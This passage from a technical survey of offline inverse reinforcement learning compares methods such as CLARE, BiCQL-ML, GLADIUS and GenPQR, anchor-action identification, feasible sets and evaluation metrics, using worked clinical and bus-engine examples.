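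Because the pessimism is part of the reward, it remains when the analyst uses the reward elsewhere. Yue and colleagues found that a policy trained in the real environment on CLARE's reward performed more stably than one trained on the true reward, and they attributed this to the pessimism. This is useful for control, but it means that the reward reflects both what the expert wanted and where the analyst had data, and someone who wants to know the clinicians' priorities can't separate the two.

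It is less clear that the pessimism has to be in the reward. Yue and colleagues also tried maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a conservative planner and no pessimism in the reward, and it failed on almost every task. But Zeng and colleagues' method has the same general design and did well in their own tests, so the failure may be specific to the algorithms Yue and colleagues combined.

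### BiCQL-ML

*BiCQL-ML* (2025) keeps the pessimism but uses neither a dynamics model nor an explicit policy. It trains a network for the action values Q and another for the reward r, in alternation. With the reward fixed, it adjusts Q to minimise

½ [Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − βV(s′)]² + α [V(s) − Q(s,a)]

averaged over the records. With Q fixed, it then adjusts r to minimise

[r(s,a) − Q(s,a) + βV(s′)]²

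The term with α comes from conservative Q-learning. Since V(s) is a smoothed maximum over the actions, reducing this term lowers high values in general while keeping up the value of the recorded action. But under soft-optimal choice, V(s) − Q(s,a) equals −log π(a|s), the behavioural cloning loss, so with demonstrations alone, the pessimism in this method is the same as behavioural cloning.

The reward step fits the reward to Q(s,a) − βV(s′), the same subtraction that the methods in the previous section use. The "ML" in its name stands for maximum likelihood, but according to the paper, the likelihood of the expert's actions doesn't depend on the reward once Q is fixed. Its gradient is therefore zero and can't be used to fit the reward.

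Both steps reduce the same squared gap. If outcomes are deterministic and the reward network is flexible enough, the reward can close the gap for any action values Q, so only the cloning loss constrains them. The method then produces a cloned policy and a reward computed from its action values. IQ-Learn penalizes large rewards, but nothing in this method determines the overall level of the action values in each state, so the reward depends on where training started.

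The paper proves convergence to a unique reward, but it assumes that every round of training brings any two candidate rewards closer together. That assumption fails if the network can represent shaped rewards. If two starting rewards differ by the shaping term Φ(s) − βΦ(s′), the first step produces action values that differ by Φ(s). The second step turns these back into rewards that differ by the same shaping term, so the distance between them never shrinks.

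Supplementary data would cause a different problem by making the action values reflect the average behaviour of everyone in the dataset. The published algorithm applies its cloning term to every record and uses the expert's records only to determine where the reward network is trained.

### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

All the model-based methods so far fit the dynamics first and then hold them fixed. But an expert's choices also contain information about the dynamics, because experts tend to choose treatments that work.

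*Inverse transition learning* uses this information in the simplest case, where the analyst already knows the reward. Suppose action a leads to state x with an unknown probability p and otherwise to state y, while action b always leads to y. Let V(x) exceed V(y) by 2, let a's immediate reward be 0.41 lower than b's, and let β = 0.9. The advantage of a over b is then −0.41 + 1.8p. If near-optimal clinicians always choose a, this advantage can't be far below zero, so p must be at least about 0.23, even if the records contain few transitions. Under soft-optimal choice, an 80/20 split between a and b would determine a single value for p, about 1.

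When the reward is also unknown, the same 80/20 split gives one equation with two unknowns:

r(s,a) − r(s,b) + 1.8p = 1.39

Assuming that the treatment always works but is unpleasant (p = 1, reward difference −0.41) fits the choices as well as assuming that it works half the time and is preferable in itself (p = 0.5, reward difference 0.49). The same trade-off affects Herman and colleagues' joint method, which appeared earlier as a way to cope with scarce records.

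Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, control the trade-off with a prior. They interpret the estimated dynamics P̂ as what the *expert believes* will happen, and choose the reward and P̂ together to maximise the average of

log π(a|s) + λ log P̂(s′|s,a)

where π is the soft-optimal policy for that reward in P̂. The number λ expresses how accurate the analyst thinks the expert's beliefs are. With a small λ, the method can explain a puzzling choice by assuming the expert had an odd belief. With a large λ, the beliefs have to match the recorded outcomes. Wei and colleagues say that without some such restriction, an analyst can't distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics.

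A large λ also produces pessimism without a separate penalty. The discounted likelihood is then approximately the expert's total reward in the records minus the expected value of V(s₀), which is what a soft-optimal policy would achieve from the start in the estimated dynamics. Maximising this difference pushes V(s₀) down. The λ term keeps the model from changing where there are recorded transitions, so the model can lower V(s₀) only where there are none, by predicting the worst outcomes that the records allow.

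Wei and colleagues tested the effect of λ on a five-by-five grid, using 100 demonstrations of 50 steps and no supplementary data. The expert walked from the lower left corner to the upper right. The reward was the logarithm of a target probability for each cell, which should have been 1 in the goal corner and 0 elsewhere.

| Method | Target probability learned for the goal |
|---|---|
| Dynamics first, then reward | 0.36 |
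| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

With λ = 0.001, the learned dynamics allowed many diagonal moves, which were impossible in the real grid, and these tended to point towards the goal. Fitting the dynamics first also led to impossible moves, but in random directions. Larger values of λ reduced the number of impossible moves. Wei and colleagues describe the λ = 0.001 case as roughly equivalent to Herman and colleagues' algorithm, so on this problem joint estimation was an improvement only when it gave enough weight to the observed transitions.

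Joint estimation can improve on fitting the dynamics first only to the extent that the analyst has restricted the reward. In the grid, the reward depended only on the cell, so any preference for one move over another had to come from where the moves led, and the choices carried information about the dynamics. If the reward can take any value for every state and action, some reward fits the choices under any dynamics, so the choices carry no information about p. The best estimate of the dynamics is then the one from the transitions alone, for any positive λ.

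Wei and colleagues also bound how far the policy's performance can be from the expert's. The policy error's contribution grows with 1/(1 − β) and the dynamics error's with 1/(1 − β)², which supports their emphasis on accurate dynamics. But the bound assumes a limited ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit each state and action, so it doesn't cover a learner that tries something the expert never did.

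### An action that nobody took

In the strict setting, where the dynamics model has to learn from the demonstrations alone, the coverage condition in Zeng and colleagues' theorem is hard to meet. For a soft-optimal expert, the condition requires coverage of every action in every state the expert visits. If the expert chooses an action once in every 1,100 visits to a state, collecting 100 examples of it takes about 110,000 visits.

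Suppose the records contain 1,000 visits by one kind of patient, and clinicians chose ventilation, a, every time over the alternative, b. If g is the difference between the two action values, rearranging the penalised soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) − r(s,b) = g − [U(s,a) − U(s,b)] − β [E_P̂(V(s′)|a) − E_P̂(V(s′)|b)]

As in the earlier thousand-visit example, g is at least about 5.8. The second term on the right depends on the penalty size the analyst chose. The third term requires a prediction for b, but the model has no examples of b from patients like these.

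If the model predicts equally good futures after both actions and no penalty applies, a's reward must exceed b's by at least 5.8. If the penalty for b is 10 points larger than the penalty for a, this lower limit falls to −4.2. The records are then compatible with clinicians who find b much more attractive in itself, by as much as 4.2 points.

The penalty also greatly weakens the training signal for the reward. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to b's reward is −1,000 times the probability that the current policy gives to b. With equal rewards and no penalty, that probability is one half and the slope is −500. A penalty of 5 on b reduces the slope to −6.7, and a penalty of 10 reduces it to −0.045. A large enough penalty therefore explains b's absence from the demonstrations almost completely, without any difference in reward. A method that starts with equal rewards, or prefers small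 ones, will leave them close to equal.

Wei and colleagues' worst-case dynamics have the same effect through a different mechanism. The model can predict a terrible outcome for b because no record contradicts that prediction, and the resulting low future value explains why nobody chose b.

This does little harm if the goal is a policy for the same hospital, where avoiding untried treatments is a sensible precaution, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know the clinicians' reward. Suppose a reliable simulator later shows that a and b lead to equally good outcomes. The analyst no longer needs the penalty, but without it, a reward that is equal for a and b predicts that clinicians will choose b half the time, although they never chose it in 1,000 visits.

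The penalty measures the *analyst's* uncertainty, which may differ from the clinicians'. Doctors do avoid treatments with unknown effects, so one could defend the penalty as a model of the clinicians themselves, but they may know exactly what b does and avoid it for that reason. The records would then be missing because of the preference that the analyst wants to infer. Adding another hospital's records of b would shrink the penalty and change the inferred reward, even if the first hospital's clinicians wanted the same things as before.

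Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the model must still predict where b leads. If it wrongly predicts that b leads to a state worth 5 more, the inferred reward for b falls by 4.5 to compensate. With or without pessimism, the inferred reward for an untried action depends mostly on assumptions about where that action leads.

### Which methods need supplementary data

As published, Zeng and colleagues' method and CLARE both rely on data beyond the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues' method could in principle learn its dynamics model from demonstrations alone, but its guarantee would then apply only if the demonstrations included every relevant action often enough.

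CLARE comes closer to a test in the strict setting, because Yue and colleagues also ran it on 10,000 expert transitions alone. Its policies outperformed cloning on all four simulated robots. There are three reasons for caution about this result:

- With only expert data, CLARE's weights give equal importance to every record the model is confident about and none to the rest. In a hospital, this could mean ignoring the rarest patients.
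- Performance improved as the cutoff u became stricter, but the best value varied between tasks, and Yue and colleagues recommend tuning it. A strictly batch learner can't run the policy to find out which value works best.
- The practical version adds a cloning term to the policy's training, so some of its performance may come from cloning.

| Method | Source of pessimism | With demonstrations alone |
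|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Penalty during planning | Possible in principle, but the published tests used separate transitions |
| Yue and colleagues | Weights in the reward update | Runs, but ignores expert records with high model uncertainty |
| *BiCQL-ML* | Conservative action values | Runs, but amounts to cloning followed by a subtraction |
| Wei and colleagues | Worst-case dynamics outside the records | Tested on a small grid; the robot tests used separate transitions |

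Joint estimation in the style of Herman and colleagues can also run on demonstrations alone, while inverse transition learning needs the reward as an input. All of these methods would benefit from supplementary records that show where an untried action leads, provided that the patients in those records respond to treatment in the same way as the original patients. Such records would replace the model's extrapolation with evidence and reduce the need for a penalty, but they wouldn't show how strongly the original clinicians prefer to avoid the action.

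## The view that the reward must be fixed by assumption or reported as a set

Any method that returns a single reward has to settle how good each state is compared with the others, because the demonstrator's choices don't determine this. IQ-Learn settles it with a penalty and QVIRL with a prior, while in BiCQL-ML it depends on where training started. Economists usually make an explicit assumption by fixing the reward of one action in every state. The alternative is to report every reward that fits the records.

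### Bus engines and dynamic discrete choice

The standard example in dynamic discrete choice is John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), which models how Harold Zurcher, a bus company's maintenance manager, decided when to replace engines. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) use a simplified version in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, where a bus's mileage runs from 1 to 20. Keeping the engine has a cost equal to the current mileage, and the mileage then rises by a random amount from 1 to 4. Replacing the engine costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1.

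Economists explain the randomness in such choices by private shocks, which lead to the same choice rule as an entropy bonus. Kang shows that when the agent takes action a, its shock averages −log π(a|s). If a manager replaces only 3% of engines at some mileage, his unrecorded reasons for replacing one must be worth about 3.5 on average when he does. Adding the average shock to the action value gives V(s) = Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) for every action.

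Rust estimated the costs with a *nested fixed-point* algorithm. An outer loop adjusts the costs to make the recorded decisions more likely. For each set of costs, an inner loop applies the soft Bellman equation until the action values settle. This takes little compute with 20 mileages, but ten more variables with 20 values each would multiply the number of states by about ten trillion. The inner loop also needs the dynamics, either known or estimated beforehand.

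Hotz and Miller avoided the inner loop by reading differences in action values from the choice frequencies. In the bus problem, the same idea also compares *states*. Replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage and always leads to mileage 1, so its action value is the same everywhere. It follows that

V(m) − V(1) = log π(replace|1) − log π(replace|m)

If the manager replaces 3% of engines at mileage 1 and 60% at mileage 5, a bus at mileage 5 is worth ln 20 (about 3.0) less than one at mileage 1. To make this comparison, the analyst must assume that a replacement costs the same at both mileages.

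### Identification with an anchor action

Suppose the analyst makes b the *anchor action* and assumes that its reward is zero in every state. The soft Bellman equation then gives Q(s,b) = β E[V(s′)|s,b], and substituting this into V(s) = Q(s,b) − log π(b|s) gives

V(s) = −log π(b|s) + β E[V(s′)|s,b]

The unknown reward has dropped out. Like the soft Bellman equation, this has exactly one bounded solution. The other quantities follow in two steps:

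Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s)

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[V(s′)|s,a]

This is Magnac and Thesmar's identification result in the notation of soft-optimal choice. V(s) is the discounted total from taking the anchor action b at every step and earning −log π(b|s) each time. An analyst with a model of the dynamics can therefore estimate V(s) by simulation. Kang warns that the simulated agent must always take the anchor action, because following the demonstrator's policy would solve a different equation.

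Return to the 80/20 example, in which a leads from s to x, b leads from s to y, and β = 0.9. Now let x and y be absorbing, so a patient who reaches one of them stays there whatever the clinicians do. Suppose they choose b 50% of the time in x and 60% of the time in y. Then

V(x) = −ln 0.5 + 0.9 V(x), so V(x) = 6.93

V(y) = −ln 0.6 + 0.9 V(y), so V(y) = 5.11

r(s,a) = 1.39 − 0.9 (6.93 − 5.11) = −0.25

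The clinicians appear to dislike a slightly and to choose it because it leads to x.

### How much rests on the anchor

Suppose that b's true reward in x is −0.2 instead of zero. The patient stays in x, so this penalty recurs daily and lowers V(x) by 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The reward of a in s rises by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, from −0.25 to 1.55, and the clinicians now appear to like a for its own sake. An anchor reward of −0.03 in x would be enough to reverse the sign.

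Other assumptions give different answers, even though all the rewards below reproduce the recorded choices exactly. The last column gives the predicted share of clinicians who would choose a if the dynamics changed so that both actions led to x.

| Assumption | V(x) − V(y) | Reward of a minus reward of b in s | Predicted share choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|
| b's reward is 0 in every state | 1.82 | −0.25 | 44% |
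| b's reward is −0.2 in x and 0 elsewhere | −0.18 | 1.55 | 82% |
| The rewards of a and b average 0 in every state | −0.20 | 1.57 | 83% |
| a's reward is 0 in every state | −2.23 | 3.40 | 97% |

An error in the anchor's reward doesn't affect predictions if it is the same in every state. If b's reward is really −0.2 everywhere, every estimated reward is 0.2 too high. We therefore only need to assume that the anchor's reward is equal across states, or differs between them by a known amount. This assumption is reasonable for a new engine, which costs the same whatever the old one's mileage. It is much harder to defend for "leave the patient off the ventilator", since a day without a ventilator is presumably worse for a patient who is struggling to breathe.

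Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is correct in the sense that, for any choice frequencies above zero and any anchor, some reward fits. But it also means the records can never show that the anchor is wrong. They can, however, refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. In y, both actions lead back to y, so that assumption predicts a 50/50 split, but the recorded split is 60/40. When a state-only reward fits, the dynamics must still be varied enough to rule out every shaping term except a constant.

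Kang and colleagues want an exact reward so that they can predict the effects of interventions, and they distinguish changes to the reward from changes to the dynamics. The anchor matters only when the dynamics change. Suppose a hospital adds a known bonus Δ(s,a) for certain treatments, and the dynamics and discount stay the same. Two rewards that differ by a shaping term still differ by that term after the bonus is added, so they predict the same new behaviour. Even the reward log π(a|s), which needs no anchor, gives the correct prediction, as long as the analyst can express the bonus in the reward's units. If a new technique changes how treatments affect patients' later states, the prediction depends on the anchor, as the table shows.

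Sampling error can distort the estimated reward as much as a wrong anchor. If a small sample put the frequency of b in x at 55% instead of 50%, V(x) would fall by 0.95 and the estimated reward of a in s would rise to 0.60. When β = 0.9, any error in −log π(b|x) causes an error ten times as large in the long-run value of an absorbing state.

### The double-sampling bias and GLADIUS

The anchor equation contains an average over next states. An analyst who doesn't want to estimate the dynamics might replace this average with the one next state in each record, and choose Q to minimise the squared gap

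[r(s,b) + βV(s′) − Q(s,b)]²

averaged over the records in which clinicians took the anchor action. For any random quantity, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The average of this loss is therefore the squared gap that the analyst wants to minimise, plus β² Var(V(s′)). If b leads with equal probability to states worth 10 and 6, the variance is 4, and with β = 0.9 the extra term is 3.24.

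More records don't remove this term. A constant term would be harmless, but this one depends on V, so minimising the loss also pulls the estimated values of the possible next states closer together. In a version of the example where b leads from s to x or y with equal probability, a's reward in s is 0.57 under the true values. If the records contain equally many anchor decisions in s, x and y, minimising the biased loss shrinks V(x) − V(y) from 1.82 to 0.04 and raises a's estimated reward to 1.37, even with unlimited data.

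Two independent next states for the same chart and treatment would solve the problem, because the analyst could multiply the two gaps together instead of squaring one. This is where the name *double sampling* comes from. Real records contain only one outcome per decision, so Kang and colleagues estimate the variance and subtract it. Their method, GLADIUS, trains a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict the value of the next state. It alternates between two steps:

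1. With Q fixed, adjust ζ to reduce [V(s′) − ζ(s,a)]² over the records. The best ζ(s,a) is the average of V(s′), and the remaining squared error is its variance.
2. With ζ fixed, adjust Q to reduce the cloning loss, −log π_Q(a|s), plus the following term for records in which the demonstrator took the anchor action:

[r(s,b) + βV(s′) − Q(s,b)]² − β² [V(s′) − ζ(s,b)]²

When b leads to states worth 10 and 6, ζ becomes 8 and the second square removes 3.24. The reward is then r̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a), which requires no model of the dynamics. Deterministic transitions have no variance to remove, so the method doesn't need ζ for them.

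GLADIUS and IQ-Learn both add a squared term to the cloning loss. IQ-Learn's term pulls every implied reward towards zero, which conflicts with fitting the choices. GLADIUS's term pulls only the anchor's implied reward towards its assumed value, and some Q both minimises the cloning loss and satisfies the anchor equation exactly. Every solution to the GLADIUS problem therefore minimises the cloning loss, but most minimisers of the cloning loss don't satisfy the anchor equation. Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is easier than recovering the reward, and they recommend plain cloning for imitation.

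They also prove that training reaches the global optimum. The proof uses the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, under which the slope of the loss can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. With N records and T updates, the error in Q over the states and actions the demonstrator visits shrinks like 1/√N plus, at best, 1/T^(1/4). Halving the second term takes 16 times as many updates.

The proof assumes that the network can represent the true Q and can adjust its output at every recorded point separately. Wide networks can meet the second requirement, but the networks in some of the bus experiments were too small to do so. They had two hidden layers of ten units, which gives about 1,150 parameters with 100 irrelevant variables added, if each variable is a single input, while the training data contained tens of thousands of distinct states.

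The requirement also causes a problem for ζ when no two charts are identical. A network that can fit every record separately will set ζ(s,b) to the single next value observed for that record, so the estimated variance is zero and the bias returns. Estimating the variance requires a ζ smooth enough to average over similar patients, so the flexibility that helps with the convergence proof can undermine the correction.

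### One classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* avoids the bias in a different way. Its method, GenPQR, requires the analyst to specify a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

The weights μ(a|s) sum to one. Putting all the weight on b makes b the anchor action, which can differ between states. Equal weights with g = 0 give the third row of the table above.

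GenPQR starts from log π(a|s), one of the rewards that fit the choices, and finds the shaping term that makes that reward satisfy the constraint.

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Treat μ as a policy and estimate its action values W for the reward log π(a|s) − g(s). Starting from W = 0, compute a target for each record, log π(a|s) − g(s) + β Σ_a′ μ(a′|s′) W(s′,a′). Then fit a new W to these targets by ordinary regression, and repeat.
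3. Compute r(s,a) = W(s,a) − Σ_a′ μ(a′|s) W(s,a′) + g(s).

In the original example with b as the anchor, W(s,a) = ln 0.8 − 0.9 × 6.93 = −6.46 and W(s,b) = ln 0.2 − 0.9 × 5.11 = −6.21. The difference is −0.25, as before.

Each regression also uses one recorded next state per decision, but the values in the target come from the previous round and stay fixed. Their variance doesn't depend on the function being fitted and can't distort the fit, so the regression converges to the average target.

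The drawback is that repeated regressions can diverge. Kang gives an example with two states and zero rewards, in which the first state always leads to the second and the second always leads to itself. The approximation forces the second state's value to be twice the first's, β is 0.99, and 99% of the records come from the first state. Kang uses this example to show that a related gradient method diverges. Repeated regression also diverges here because each round multiplies any nonzero estimate by about 1.94, even though the true values are zero and the approximation can represent them.

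GenPQR's error bound rules this out with assumptions about coverage and how well the regression can represent its targets. One coverage condition limits the ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s). If clinicians choose the anchor 1% of the time in some state, the ratio there is 100, which loosens the bound. With equal weights on two actions that clinicians choose 73% and 27% of the time, the largest ratio is 1.85. Spreading the weights therefore makes estimation easier, but the analyst must then know the average reward of the actions instead of the reward of one action.

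Another condition is that someone who always followed μ would, in the long run, visit every state the demonstrator reaches. The bus problem fails this condition when replacement is the anchor, because a manager who replaced the engine every period would never see a mileage above 1. The method may still work there, but this guarantee doesn't apply.

The weights can also match the demonstrator's own policy, in which case g(s) is the average reward the demonstrator earns in each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests estimating this from a separate dataset of states and measured outcomes. This removes the need to assume g, provided the outcomes measure the reward. A strictly batch learner has no such dataset, so it has to assume g.

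### Reporting every compatible reward

An analyst who can't defend any of these assumptions can report a *feasible set*, which contains every reward consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour. Most work on feasible sets assumes that the demonstrator is optimal rather than soft-optimal, so a reward belongs to the set if no policy would earn more under it than the demonstrator's policy.

Because the data don't show where untried actions lead, Lazzati and colleagues (2024) use two sets of rewards. The outer set contains every reward that could be feasible given the data, and the inner set contains only those that are certainly feasible.

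Suppose a patient's stay has one decision, and clinicians always choose action a, which leads to outcome x. Nobody has tried action b, which might lead to x or y. Consider rewards that give 1 for ending in x, 0.5 for ending in y and nothing for b itself, but differ in their reward for a.

| Reward for a | Total from a | Total from b | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 or 0.5 | In both sets |
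| −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 or 0.5 | In the outer set only |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 1 or 0.5 | In neither set |

The second reward is feasible only if b leads to y, which these clinicians' records can't show.

With finite records, estimation errors might put a reward in the wrong set. Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms, IRLO and the more cautious PIRLO. PIRLO needs more data, but with high probability the true feasible set contains its inner set and lies within its outer set. They call this caution pessimism. Unlike the penalties in model-based methods, which change the inferred reward where data are scarce, PIRLO's pessimism widens the gap between the two sets, so the analyst can see which rewards remain uncertain.

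An analyst can test whether a particular reward belongs to the set, even though the set is infinite and cannot be listed. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO for this as a sanity check. A hospital that has written down its treatment priorities could learn that they are certainly consistent with what its clinicians do, that they are certainly inconsistent, or that the data do not settle the question. Passing the check is only weak evidence for a reward, because a constant reward always passes.

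The same approach works with soft-optimal choice if the analyst replaces an exact anchor with a range, and it shows how strong an assumption a conclusion needs. If b's reward in x lies between −0.2 and 0, and is 0 elsewhere, then a's reward in s lies between −0.25 and 1.55, so the analyst can't tell from the records whether clinicians like a. If the analyst can justify a range of −0.02 to 0, the interval narrows to between −0.25 and −0.07, which supports the conclusion that clinicians dislike a.

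### Reward compatibility

Feasible sets have two practical weaknesses. They treat a reward that narrowly fails the test in the same way as one that fails badly, and Lazzati and colleagues (2025) prove that no algorithm can learn them efficiently when the state space is large, even if the reward and dynamics are linear in known features. They propose measuring *reward compatibility* instead. For a candidate reward r, they calculate

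(best possible expected total under r) − (demonstrator's expected total under r)

The smaller this shortfall, the more compatible the reward, and a reward with zero shortfall is in the feasible set. In the table above, the reward that gives −0.2 for a has a shortfall of 0.2 if b leads to x and zero if b leads to y. The third reward has a shortfall of 0.6 if b leads to x and 0.1 if b leads to y. Because the offline data don't show where b leads, Lazzati and colleagues define robust versions of the measure in the same way as the two feasible sets.

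The measure suits human demonstrators, who are rarely optimal. If the analyst knows that clinicians fall short of their own best by between L and U, the plausible rewards are those under which the clinicians' shortfall is in that range. But the range is another assumption that the analyst can't check against the records.

The offline algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, classifies candidate rewards as compatible or not. For S states, episodes of H steps and accuracy ε, the number of samples it needs to estimate the dynamics is at most of order

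H⁴ (S + log(1/δ)) log(1/δ) / (ε² d_min)

up to further logarithmic factors, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Here d_min is the coverage term described earlier, the probability of the rarest state and action in the batch data. Doubling the length of a stay multiplies the bound by 16. The guarantee applies only to finite problems. Lazzati and colleagues extend their online algorithm to large state spaces with linear structure, but leave the offline version for future work because their definition of coverage doesn't carry over.

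A high degree of compatibility can also be misleading, because dividing every reward by 10 divides the shortfall by 10. A ranking by compatibility therefore favours rewards under which all policies earn similar returns, unless the analyst compares only rewards of a similar scale.

### Evidence from several environments

Choices made under different dynamics can reduce the ambiguity without an anchor, as in the earlier example of a second hospital where both a and b lead to x. They can also test an anchor, such as the assumption that b's reward is zero everywhere. If the second hospital's clinicians have the same reward and choose a in 44% of cases, their choices are consistent with that assumption. If they choose a in 82% of cases, the assumption is wrong, and a reward of −0.2 for b in x would explain the difference.

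The example also quantifies Cao and colleagues' warning about settings that are nearly alike. In this hospital, an error of one percentage point in the share choosing a changes the inferred difference in immediate reward by only about 0.04. If a still led to x but b led to x 10% of the time and to y otherwise, the analyst would have to infer V(x) − V(y) from the small difference between the two hospitals. With the share choosing a near 80%, the same error would then change the inferred difference in immediate reward by about 0.6.

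Villin and colleagues turn this into a procedure for choosing environments. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and measure how much a change in the weights would alter the expert's behaviour under each set of dynamics. Shaping changes do not alter behaviour in the original hospital but can alter it under other dynamics. The algorithm first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly requests demonstrations under the dynamics that would add the most information.

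After n rounds, a policy trained on the learned reward falls short of the best policy by an amount of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, even under the least favourable of the available dynamics. This rate doesn't depend on how many sets of dynamics there are. For dynamics outside the available set, the same rate holds up to a bias that more demonstrations can't remove, because it reflects aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

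A fixed archive may not permit any of this. The learner has to rely on whatever variation in the dynamics the records contain, and nobody chose that variation to be informative. It also has to estimate each hospital's dynamics from those records, whereas Villin and colleagues assume their algorithm is given the dynamics. Villin and colleagues also assume the learner knows how random the expert's choices are, and a wrong value adds to the error.

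The hardest assumption to check is that the reward is the same in every environment. Hospitals whose patients respond differently to treatment may also differ in staffing, costs and the wishes of patients' families, which can all change what clinicians are trying to achieve. Records from before and after a new ventilation technique have a similar problem, because clinicians may still be learning how well it works. If clinicians' choices differ between two such datasets, the analyst has to decide how much of the difference comes from the dynamics and how much from the reward. With only two environments, attributing all of it to the dynamics can produce a precise but wrong reward.

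## How success is measured without a simulator

With only a fixed set of demonstrations, an analyst can't run a learned policy to see how well it works or compare a learned reward with the true one. Most published tests therefore use demonstrations recorded in a simulator. The researchers withhold the simulator while a method learns, then use it to score the result.

### Benchmark environments and the normalised return

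To test EDM, Jarrett and colleagues recorded between 1 and 15 episodes from agents trained on the true reward and gave each method only these recordings. They then ran each learned policy for 300 live episodes and averaged its return. They repeated the procedure 50 times with different recordings and newly initialised networks, since a policy learned from one episode can depend heavily on the episode chosen.

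Their tasks came from Gym, OpenAI's collection of standard environments. In CartPole, the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. In Acrobot, it swings a chain of joints up to a given height, and in LunarLander, it lands a rocket. The simulated robots in earlier sections, such as HalfCheetah and Walker2d, also come from Gym and run on the MuJoCo physics engine. D4RL is a public collection of recordings for these robots and other tasks. Its "expert" recordings come from a near-optimal agent and its "medium" ones from a partly trained agent. A strictly batch test can use the expert recordings, but adding the medium ones makes it a test with supplementary data.

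Returns on different tasks have different units, so researchers usually report a *normalised return*:

100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (demonstrator's return − random policy's return)

If a random policy earns 20 and the demonstrator earns 500, a policy that earns 380 scores 75, or 0.75 in some papers, which leave out the factor of 100.

The same score can mean different things on different tasks. When Smith and colleagues ran the policies behind the D4RL recordings, the medium policy scored 43 on HalfCheetah and 88 on Ant, a four-legged robot. A score of 80 is therefore far above the medium policy on HalfCheetah but below it on Ant. The expert policies, run without the usual randomness in their actions, scored between 94 and 122 instead of exactly 100.

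Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object to the endpoints of the scale. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning came within the expert's margin of error on nearly all of the seven control tasks they tried, so almost any method looks good compared with a random policy. They suggest carefully optimised cloning as the lower endpoint and, as the upper one, an interactive learner that can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. They also argue that these tasks are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers see in real robots.

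Some researchers make the tasks harder by keeping only every nth recorded state and action. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, choose not to do this because it has little practical justification. A hospital, for example, has no reason to discard most of its records before learning from them.

### Agreement with held-out decisions

For the intensive-care records, Jarrett and colleagues could not run a policy or look up the true reward, so they used *action matching*, which scores a policy by how often it agrees with the demonstrator on records held out from training. They reported accuracy and two measures based on how the policy ranks cases. One of these, the AUC, is the chance that the policy gives a higher probability of ventilation to a random day when clinicians ventilated than to a random day when they didn't.

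Action matching estimates how well the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions in states that the *demonstrator* reaches. It assumes that future demonstrators and patients resemble the recorded ones. Even when they do, a policy that imitates the demonstrator less closely can score higher. Suppose clinicians ventilate 73% of patients with a certain chart. A policy that always ventilates these patients agrees with 73% of held-out decisions, but one that matches the clinicians' rate by ventilating 73% at random agrees with only 61% (0.73² + 0.27²). If the analyst scores each policy by its most probable action, both get 73%.

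Held-out likelihood does distinguish the two policies. The exact copy has an average log loss of 0.58, while the policy that always ventilates has an infinite loss as soon as clinicians choose not to ventilate. Likelihood is therefore a better measure than accuracy when demonstrators randomise, but neither measures the consequences of disagreeing with the demonstrator.

**A policy with high agreement can still deviate in most runs.** Suppose a policy agrees with a deterministic demonstrator on 95% of steps and its errors are independent. The chance that a 100-step run contains no deviation is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the average run contains five. If a single deviation can ruin a run, this policy could fail almost every time.

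The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose all the errors fall on one kind of patient, who accounts for a tenth of the runs, and the policy is wrong on half the steps in those runs. Overall agreement is still 95%, but 90% of runs contain no deviation. An analyst should therefore look at how errors are distributed across runs as well as at average agreement.

A policy can often disagree with the demonstrator without losing any reward. Suppose there are two possible actions at each of 100 steps, and on 60 of those steps both actions lead to the same outcome and reward. A policy that matches the demonstrator on half of those 60 steps and on all of the other 40 agrees on only 70% of steps but loses no reward. Another policy might agree on 99 steps and lose a lot of reward by choosing the wrong action on the remaining one.

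Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, showed that similar changes in a policy's average prediction error can have very different effects on its success rate. They tested a robot that puts a lid on a box, adding noise to one trained policy in two ways that changed its average error by almost the same amount. Small disturbances throughout the task reduced the success rate by 4 percentage points, while larger ones concentrated at the moment of aligning the lid reduced it by 40 points.

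Spencer and colleagues focus on another reason that live performance differs from held-out error, which is that the policy's own actions become part of its later inputs. Their example is a self-driving car that learns to brake from human drivers. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the current one very well. If drivers switch between accelerating and braking once every 50 steps, a policy that only repeats the previous action agrees with them 98% of the time. In held-out records the previous action is always the human driver's, so the policy is wrong for only one step at each switch, but on the road it repeats its own previous action, so once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

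The same could happen with ventilation if yesterday's treatment is on the chart. Some researchers attribute such failures to confusion about what causes the demonstrator's actions. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner could observe all the relevant variables in the cases they examined. They blame limited data or a policy class that can't represent the expert, and say feedback makes the resulting errors worse.

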